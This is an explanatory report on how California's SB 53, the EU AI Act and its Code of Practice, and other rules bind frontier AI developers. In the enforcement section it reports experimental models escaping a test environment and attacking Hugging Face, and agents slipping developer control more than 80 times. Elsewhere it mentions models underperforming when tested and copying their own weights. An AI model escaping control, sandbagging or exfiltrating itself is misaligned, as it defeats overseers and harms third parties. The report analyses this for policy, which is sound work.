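# Which AI safety requirements bind frontier developers when state, national and international rules differ

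## How an AI safety rule comes to bind a developer

Frontier AI regulation is the law and official guidance governing companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in most fields and operate a computer for a user. Few companies train such models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024, the European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute that covers these companies, and Congress is debating a national rule that might displace the state ones. A developer usually offers the same model in many places, so several of these laws can apply to it at once, and they differ in whom they cover and what they require.

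A rule binds in law if someone can penalise a breach of it, and in practice if it changes what the developer does. Rules often bind in only one of these ways. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) noted in *The State of State AI Law* that leading developers were already publishing some of what three state bills would have made them publish. A statute that requires what a company already does binds in law but changes little unless the company later wants to stop. A rule can also bind in practice where it has no legal force. For example, a developer may extend to customers in Texas a safeguard that only California requires, though nobody in Texas could fine it for leaving the safeguard out.

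### Which models the laws cover

Most of these laws define their scope by training compute, which Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define as the total number of operations used to train a model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares it to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus. One Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At full rated speed, which chips don't reach in real training runs, ten thousand A100s would need a little over five weeks to perform 10^25 operations and about a year to perform 10^26.

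The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The three US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training) by the developer. They also have a separate category, large frontier developers, for those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked.

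A developer can estimate a model's training compute cheaply before the run starts, whereas tests of the model's abilities have to wait until it exists. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the amount used without learning trade secrets. Compute also rises with spending, so a compute threshold leaves out small firms without a written exemption. It roughly tracks capability too, since researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it learns from its training data. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter for deciding which models regulators look at, and that it should generally not decide which safeguards a model needs.

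Heim and Koessler thought the training-compute threshold would be hard to cheat, since a developer that cuts compute generally ends up with a weaker and so less dangerous model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, is less confident. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more computation when it runs, by reasoning for longer or sampling many answers. The thresholds Ansari reviews do not count that computation. Ansari's figures are illustrations, not measurements, and Ansari would still keep the threshold as a pre-screen.

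The EU and the states count fine-tuning toward a model's total training compute. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning and similar refinements can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute would, yet fine-tuning typically used only about 1% of the compute of the main run. On those 2024 figures, counting fine-tuning would barely raise a model's total even when it greatly improved the model's abilities.

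The compute thresholds also cover more models every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. Sexton reports that only a handful were thought to have passed the American threshold of 10^26 by mid-2025. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, a pace that would take it from the EU threshold to the American one in about twenty months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

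### What a covered developer has to do

Publishing and reporting duties center on the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Some laws also require a report on each new model. Under incident duties, the developer must tell a public authority about events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The state laws call such an event a critical safety incident; the EU's term, serious incident, is broader. Evaluation duties require the developer to find out what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.

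AI safety rules largely agree on the basics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, covers nine state bills, codes and voluntary schemes. All nine include a safety framework, some form of publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks found. They differ on the role of outsiders, where two quite different jobs often go by the same name.

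In an external evaluation, experts independent of the developer test the model. In a compliance audit, an independent firm checks whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to test for bioweapons knowledge before each release, the auditor looks for proof that the test took place and may never use the model. An evaluator tries to get the model to give instructions for making a bioweapon, regardless of what the developer promised. A developer with a dangerous model could therefore pass an audit if it promised little in its framework.

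Phillips-Robins and Singer distinguish between two requirements. As of July 2025, Michigan's bill required a yearly audit of the developer's compliance with the law and its own protocol, while California's only required developers to disclose any outside testing of their models. CSIS treats both as "third-party evaluations", so a claim that a state requires third-party evaluation can mean either one.

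### How a law reaches a company

A legislature can apply a rule based on where a company has its headquarters or charter, where it develops its model, or where it offers the model. This choice determines what a company must do to avoid the rule. It can avoid the first kind by moving its registered office and the second by training elsewhere, but avoiding the third means giving up customers.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if they have no establishment there. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An American company that trains a model in Iowa and sells it in Paris therefore falls under the Act. Training a model in Paris does not make a company a provider on the EU market if it sells the model only outside the EU.

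The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 likewise applied to models deployed in the state. As Phillips-Robins and Singer describe it, that version would have barred a large developer from deploying a model in New York if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass death or of a billion dollars in damage. It would not have stopped the developer from releasing the same model in New Jersey.

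### Duplication, difference and conflict

When several laws apply to one company, the burden they impose can vary greatly depending on how they overlap. People loosely call all of these overlaps a patchwork.

AI safety rules from different jurisdictions sometimes duplicate each other. If two states impose the same requirement to publish a safety framework, one document satisfies both, but the developer has to file it twice and a second regulator may read it.

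More often the rules differ, but a developer can satisfy both by obeying the stricter one. Suppose State A requires notice of an incident within ten days and State B requires it within three. A developer that reports every incident within three days obeys both. This gets harder when each law is stricter on a different point, for example if B has the shorter deadline but A has the wider definition of an incident. A company that wants one procedure must then combine B's deadline with A's definition, which is more than either state requires. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) predicted that multinational firms in general may end up obeying a rule tougher than any single regulator wrote when they cannot separate their markets.

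True conflicts are rarer. For example, Country A might order a developer to give its regulator the full results of a weapons test, while Country B, where the developer ran the test, forbids sending those results abroad. Following the stricter rule does not help, because obeying A breaks B's law. The developer can leave one of the two countries, get an exemption or break a law. This kind of conflict arises only when one law forbids what the other requires, or when the two laws require actions that no one can carry out together. Two laws that require different amounts of disclosure do not conflict, even if complying with both is burdensome.

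### When one jurisdiction sets the rule for everyone

Developers might follow the strictest law everywhere if doing so satisfies all the others. Trade scholars have argued for decades about whether companies in general do this.

In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel proposed the California effect. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) explains how it works. Firms that want to sell in a large, rich market with strict standards must meet them. Once they have paid to comply, they gain from making similar products for every market. They then have a reason to lobby their home government for the same standard, partly because it burdens domestic rivals who have not yet adapted.

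Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, carried the argument over to the EU. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, held that the EU can shape rules abroad without treaties or other nations' cooperation. When companies follow its rules worldwide of their own accord, the effect is de facto; when other governments copy the rules into their own law, it is de jure. Bradford's later article gives five conditions for a jurisdiction to have this power:

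1. Its market is too large for firms to abandon. American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, could ignore the EU's rules on recyclable parts, but Japanese and Korean ones could not.
2. It has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish those who break them.
3. It wants strict rules, since a lax rule gives nobody abroad a reason to change.
4. It regulates something that cannot move away. Consumers stay put, whereas capital leaves.
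5. Firms cannot easily, or cheaply, keep different standards in different markets.

Bradford (2021) said in *The European Union in a globalised world* that this last condition, non-divisibility, "does the most analytical work". It takes several forms. A merger is legally indivisible because two companies cannot merge in one country only, so when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval no longer mattered. Google, on Bradford's account, adjusted its operations worldwide because it found it technically difficult to isolate its European data collection. Dow Chemical could presumably have made separate products for Europe but brought its whole output into line with EU chemicals law. The effect fails where companies can cheaply treat markets differently. Film companies sold DVDs with a different code for each region, and a firm that pays European wages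 in Europe can pay lower ones elsewhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, write that every company must decide whether to stay in the strict market and, if it stays, whether to sell one product everywhere or two. The second decision depends heavily on what they call early forking. If compliance requires a change early in development, a company selling two products must maintain two separate lines of technology from that point on, which makes a single compliant product look cheaper.

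The opposite prediction is a race to the bottom: firms will move to places with lax rules, and governments will weaken their laws to keep them. The standard example is Delaware. American states competed for chartering fees by relaxing their rules, and Delaware won. They could compete this way because an American company can incorporate in any state and do business in all of them.

There is little evidence for this outside cases like chartering. Vogel and Kagan's review of the research found that environmental rules had little influence on where firms located, largely because compliance cost little compared with their other expenses. In one account they discuss, by Spar and Yoffie, a damaging race requires interchangeable products or inputs, large differences between jurisdictions, low sunk costs and low costs of moving. These conditions rarely occur together. Governments may still hold back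 from regulating because they fear losing business, even if that fear is mistaken, and this effect is much harder to measure.

The California effect does not always occur, either. Princen (2004), in *Trading Up in the Transatlantic Relationship*, compared two European measures that restricted or threatened North American trade, and found the effect for data protection but not for the ban on hormone-treated beef. Perkins and Neumayer, in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found evidence consistent with it in car emission standards. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied industry spending on pollution control in US states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California itself played at most a minor role.

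### What this predicts for AI

A developer can train a model wherever there are chips and electricity, and users need not know where that was. A law that applies to training within a jurisdiction therefore encourages the race to the bottom. The risk is smaller than one might fear, because a company that has built its own data centre has sunk costs of the kind that Spar and Yoffie say prevent such races. Users stay where they are, so if a jurisdiction's law applies to release, the developer must comply or do without the users there.

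A developer can vary a model by jurisdiction more easily at release than in training. A training run yields one set of weights, so making a strict version and a lax version from the start would mean paying for two runs, the most expensive form of early forking. At release, the developer can launch later in one region, switch off a feature there or block users by location. Duties that shape the model itself will therefore probably spread across borders, while duties that apply only at release will probably stay local or lead the developer to withhold the product.

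The duties compared here differ in how easily a developer can confine them to one jurisdiction. Once a developer has evaluated a model for a strict regulator, that model has been evaluated wherever it is released. A safety framework published for California can also be read in South Korea, although the developer can write a separate one for South Korea. Incident reports are easy to keep separate, since a report to one authority need not go to another. The monitoring that detects incidents is harder to limit to one state's users.

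Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that risk management and record-keeping rules were likely to spread beyond the EU. They expected notices telling people they are talking to a chatbot to spread weakly, because a firm could show them only to Europeans. They wrote in August 2022, before the AI Act included duties for general-purpose models, and looked mainly at products such as medical devices, so their reasoning applies to those models better than their ratings of individual rules do.

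Magnuson's *The Race to the Middle* describes how state legislators may adopt mainstream rules, partly because businesses ask for familiar ones and partly because staying near the centre lowers the risk of federal intervention. American AI law fits this pattern rather well so far. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice passed.

### The regimes and their status in early December 2026

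- European Union: the AI Act is in force, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary.
- California: SB 53, signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026.
- New York: the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- Illinois: SB 315 became law in 2026.
- South Korea: the AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026.
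- United States, federal: there is no statute on frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release.
- Michigan and Massachusetts: HB 4668 and S. 2630 were still bills in June 2026, when CSIS's comparison ends.
- International: the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in May 2024, are voluntary.

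## California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models. Its core duties have applied since January 1, 2026, and the state's yearly reports begin in January 2027, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

Most of the duties concern what the act calls catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

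- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. It does not cover a chatbot that encourages one user's suicide.

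The act has no express territorial limit. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, and the definition has no condition about where the company is based, trains or sells. A court might still infer a limit. So far this has mattered little, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

### Duties of every frontier developer

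A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report only has to give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It doesn't have to include any safety information. A developer can put the required items in its system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model. No developer has to publish a report for a model that only its own staff use, or that it shares with outsiders mainly for testing.

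Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how the developers manage that risk. A statement made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances is exempt. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The whistleblower rules bar a developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They protect reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Any temporary court order protecting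 the employee stays in force during an appeal.

SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. The title overstates the problem slightly, since California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. But that law covers reports of lawbreaking, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal may have no protection.

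Only large frontier developers face the act's fines, so a smaller developer that never publishes a transparency report breaks the law but cannot be fined under it. The attorney general might be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, and an employee can still sue over retaliation. Otherwise, the act's duties have little legal force for smaller developers.

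### Additional duties of large frontier developers

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include what level of capability the company treats as potentially catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews them before a release and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft, responds to incidents and makes sure its staff follow the framework, as well as how it draws on national and international standards and when it will update the document. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

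Large developers must include in their transparency reports a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments done under the framework, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators complies by reporting that fact.

The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months unless the company notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." Developers use new models before selling them, for instance to write code, and a report published on release day comes too late to warn anyone about that stage.

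A large developer may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework, and it must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. It must send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses the channel, and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in them.

A developer may redact any document it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

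### A self-written promise as law

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, described it as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law does not list tests a model must pass or set a maximum level of risk. However, large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

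Under SB 53, a company that promises more in its safety framework can be held liable for more. For example, if a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and then skips the test once, the attorney general can sue even if the model turns out to be harmless. A competitor that made no such promise could release an identical model untested without penalty.

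Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in November 2025 that a company can promise little or rewrite its promise. The text of the act mostly supports this objection. A framework must address all ten subjects, but one with weak or vague commitments would probably comply. A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification. Since the 30 days run from the modification, a company could apparently drop a test, release the model and explain the change weeks later. SB 53 may even encourage vaguer frameworks. Since the start of 2026, a company has risked much more by making a precise promise it might not keep, which gives its lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may".

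Defenders of the design can reply that publication and liability for false statements still constrain the company. A developer that lowers its standards has to do so publicly and give reasons, and journalists, customers and legislators can compare the two versions. If it publishes a strong framework but does something weaker in practice, it breaks the framework and probably misleads the public as well. The good-faith exception would not fully protect it, because that exception covers false statements and not a failure to follow the framework. Rewriting the framework later does not undo an earlier breach.

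Under SB 53, a developer may set a low safety standard as long as it does so openly and doesn't claim to follow a higher one. How much this protects people depends on whether publicly lowering its standard would hurt the developer in a way it cares about, which the act cannot guarantee.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see the law's main purpose differently. On their account, SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and generates evidence that later laws can build on. They list the proper level of detail in a framework among the choices California still has to make as it implements the act. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose work shaped SB 53, and has since joined Anthropic.)

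### How large the fine is

The maximum fine for one violation amounts to 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold for large frontier developers, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

The total penalty could be higher, because the act does not define what counts as one violation. If a framework requires five tests and the developer skips all of them for two models, a court might count one violation, two or ten. The amount also depends on the severity of the violation. Only the attorney general can bring the case.

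Even ten maximum fines would amount to far less than the value of launching a leading model a few weeks early. A company that cared only about the fine would often do better to break its promise and pay. The official finding that the company broke its promise probably matters more than the money, because it could hurt the company with customers and legislators and in other lawsuits.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

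SB 1047, an earlier California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have gone much further. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the model down completely and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model for such harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope. Operators of computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers meant to train a covered model.

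Under SB 1047, a developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30% for repeat offences, if the model caused death, injury, certain other harms or an imminent risk to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a developer to stop. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* notes that SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over a violation of any provision, whereas SB 53 penalises only a specified set of failures.

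SB 53 and SB 1047 differ most in how much they demand of the developers they cover. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. That objection does not explain the difference between the bills very well, because SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold and places its heaviest duties on the richest companies.

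After the veto, Newsom convened a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency about companies' risk assessments and a system for reporting incidents. It drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published on July 9, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced amendments to SB 53 that drew on the report.

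The bill became weaker again before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including these:

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audits | Independent audits from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
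| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summary to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general could make them by regulation | Legislature decides, on the Department of Technology's advice |

The amendments also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that had caused harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The industry was divided over the bill, which Anthropic supported and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed. Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

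### Enforcement up to early December 2026

As of early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, Attorney General Rob Bonta appears not to have sought a fine under it. Both of the main public disputes over the law have centred on OpenAI.

The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching it without keeping the safety commitments that SB 53 had just made binding. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) indicates that the company denied having broken the law. The Midas Project could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both its rules and its risk rating, so publication had some of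 the effect that the law's defenders expect. But outsiders cannot sue to enforce a framework, and the accusation has no consequence under SB 53 unless the attorney general takes it up.

The second dispute began in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the stricter SB 1047. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

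The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute in its caption, but not SB 53. Its accusations are still close to what SB 53 prohibits. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, that it takes the problem seriously, and that it has shared information with Bonta's office.

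Bonta likely has two reasons to rely on the older laws. SB 53's penalty section provides only for a fine, whereas he also wants a court order making OpenAI stop the risky conduct. SB 53's rules also concern catastrophic risk, and he might struggle to show that the Hugging Face attack came near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which a nuisance claim does not require. The state could still argue within the unfair competition claim that OpenAI violated SB 53, since the act leaves existing remedies intact.

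The suit also shows a weakness in the "verify" half of SB 53. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the right to request unredacted safety records. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of what they publish but gives the attorney general no new right to see them.

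The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anything about the incident reports it receives until January 2027, when its first anonymised yearly summary is due. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports and the Department of Technology's advice on who the law should cover are due then too. Incident reports and the summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them to check whether developers have filed. Bonta has meanwhile moved to change the law. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that he and a state senator have proposed a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better.

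## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks they find, whereas California's SB 53 mostly lets large developers choose their own safety practices and then holds them to what they publish. A "provider" is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act states these testing and risk-reduction duties in a few broad sentences, and the voluntary Code of Practice details how a provider can meet them.

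### The four duties

Article 55 of the Act covers providers of models with systemic risk. The text, which RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces, requires them to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
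- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 55's duty to mitigate. Under SB 53, a company can find a serious risk, describe it honestly and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allows the release. In the EU, the same release would probably breach Article 55. But the article doesn't define how much mitigation is enough or which tests count as state of the art, so a provider would struggle to tell from the Act alone whether it was complying.

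Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which answers these questions. The companies that have signed the chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Meta declined to sign it.

### What signing changes

A company that signs the Code can rely on it to explain how it complies with the law, but signing doesn't give the company legal immunity. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would mean that a company following the Code counted as obeying the law until someone showed otherwise.

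A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same four duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. In guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Commission expects such a provider to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. If a company tested its models only with its own staff, its gap analysis would have to note that the Code calls for outside evaluators and explain why in-house testing is good enough.

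The guidelines also warn providers outside the Code to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

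A company that refuses to sign the Code gains some freedom over its methods, but it still has to justify them by comparison with the Code. The Code therefore influences companies that don't sign it, even though signing is voluntary.

If a signatory breaks a commitment in the Code, the Commission would have to show that the company also infringed the Act, whereas a Californian developer violates the law just by breaking its own framework. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but the Act doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. Presumably a company that kept them could ask for a smaller fine.

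### Deciding whether to release a model

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's text. Signatories must write a safety framework, assess each model's risks before release and decide whether those risks are acceptable. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a long list of examples that includes threats to privacy and democratic processes.

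For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. It might set one tier at helping a trained biologist and a higher one at helping a novice. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then decides which tiers are acceptable with which safeguards, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

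Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If they haven't, they must add safeguards and reassess, and where necessary hold the model back or withdraw it. SB 53 contains no such rule. However, each signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, so a less cautious company could approve a model that another would hold back.

The Code limits this freedom by making the company justify its decision to the AI Office. By the time it releases a model, a signatory must send the office a Model Report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With these, the office can check whether a test measured what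 the company claims. Signatories must generally update the report every six months for their most capable models.

A company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release, and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The model may then be on sale for three weeks before the office sees the test results. The Code doesn't require the office to approve a release.

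The AI Office gets much more from a signatory than California's authorities get under SB 53, but the public may get less. The AI Office receives the signatory's framework unredacted, and its Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer covered by both regimes therefore has to write one document for the AI Office and another for the public, and neither can fully replace the other.

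### Outside evaluators

Unlike SB 53, the Code requires signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as their own testers for each systemic risk, unless an exception applies.

The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, as well as proper information security. They may not depend on the developer for finances, operations or management. The developer still chooses and presumably pays them. A single fee probably doesn't make an evaluator dependent, but an organisation that earned most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

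**Similarly safe models.** A signatory can skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. There must also be no other good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. The company then has to show that:

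- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- no other known difference between the models would materially raise the risk.

This exception spares a developer from repeating the whole exercise for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. A new flagship model that clearly beats its predecessors would not qualify, but a series of slightly stronger models might. A model that used the exception can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, since it too will have gone through the risk assessment, so a developer could compare each model only with the last. The AI Office could object that the risk had materially increased along the way,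 but the Code does not limit the length of such a series.

The Code also excuses a signatory from external evaluation if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the exception in its Model Report. A shortage of evaluators therefore doesn't block a release. A company could try to exploit this by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept, though it would have to defend its search to the AI Office.

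Evaluators need time to adapt their tests, run them, find bugs and run them again. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple test. SB 53 sets no minimum, so a developer that gave outside evaluators two days with a model could report their involvement and still comply.

Evaluators should, as appropriate, get the model version with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the public version refuses to help with a pathogen, the evaluator still can't tell how much help the model could give to a user who gets around the refusals or to someone who steals the weights. Evaluators may also need the model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem) and data on its internal activity.

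This kind of access can make theft easier, so the Code tells companies to weigh the security risks and protect against them. That is reasonable, but a company that is reluctant to share can also cite those risks as a credible reason to share less.

The Code requires testers to at least match the skill and effort of the people who might realistically misuse the model, and to guard against the model deliberately performing badly when it detects a test. A weak test would therefore fall short of the Code even if the developer accurately described the test and its reassuring result. That description would be enough under a law that requires only disclosure.

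Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe under the Code. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and normally may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. SB 53 does not give outside researchers access or protection.

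### The minimum security goal

The Code requires each signatory to set a security goal for protecting its weights that covers at least insiders and "non-state external threats". SB 53 doesn't specify which attackers a developer must protect its weights against.

The glossary defines the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They start with major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the company. Insiders include employees, spies who get hired, and AI models, which might copy their own weights out of the company's systems.

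The Code lists measures for meeting the goal, such as encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every copy, checking the backgrounds of staff with access and running models inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments). A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

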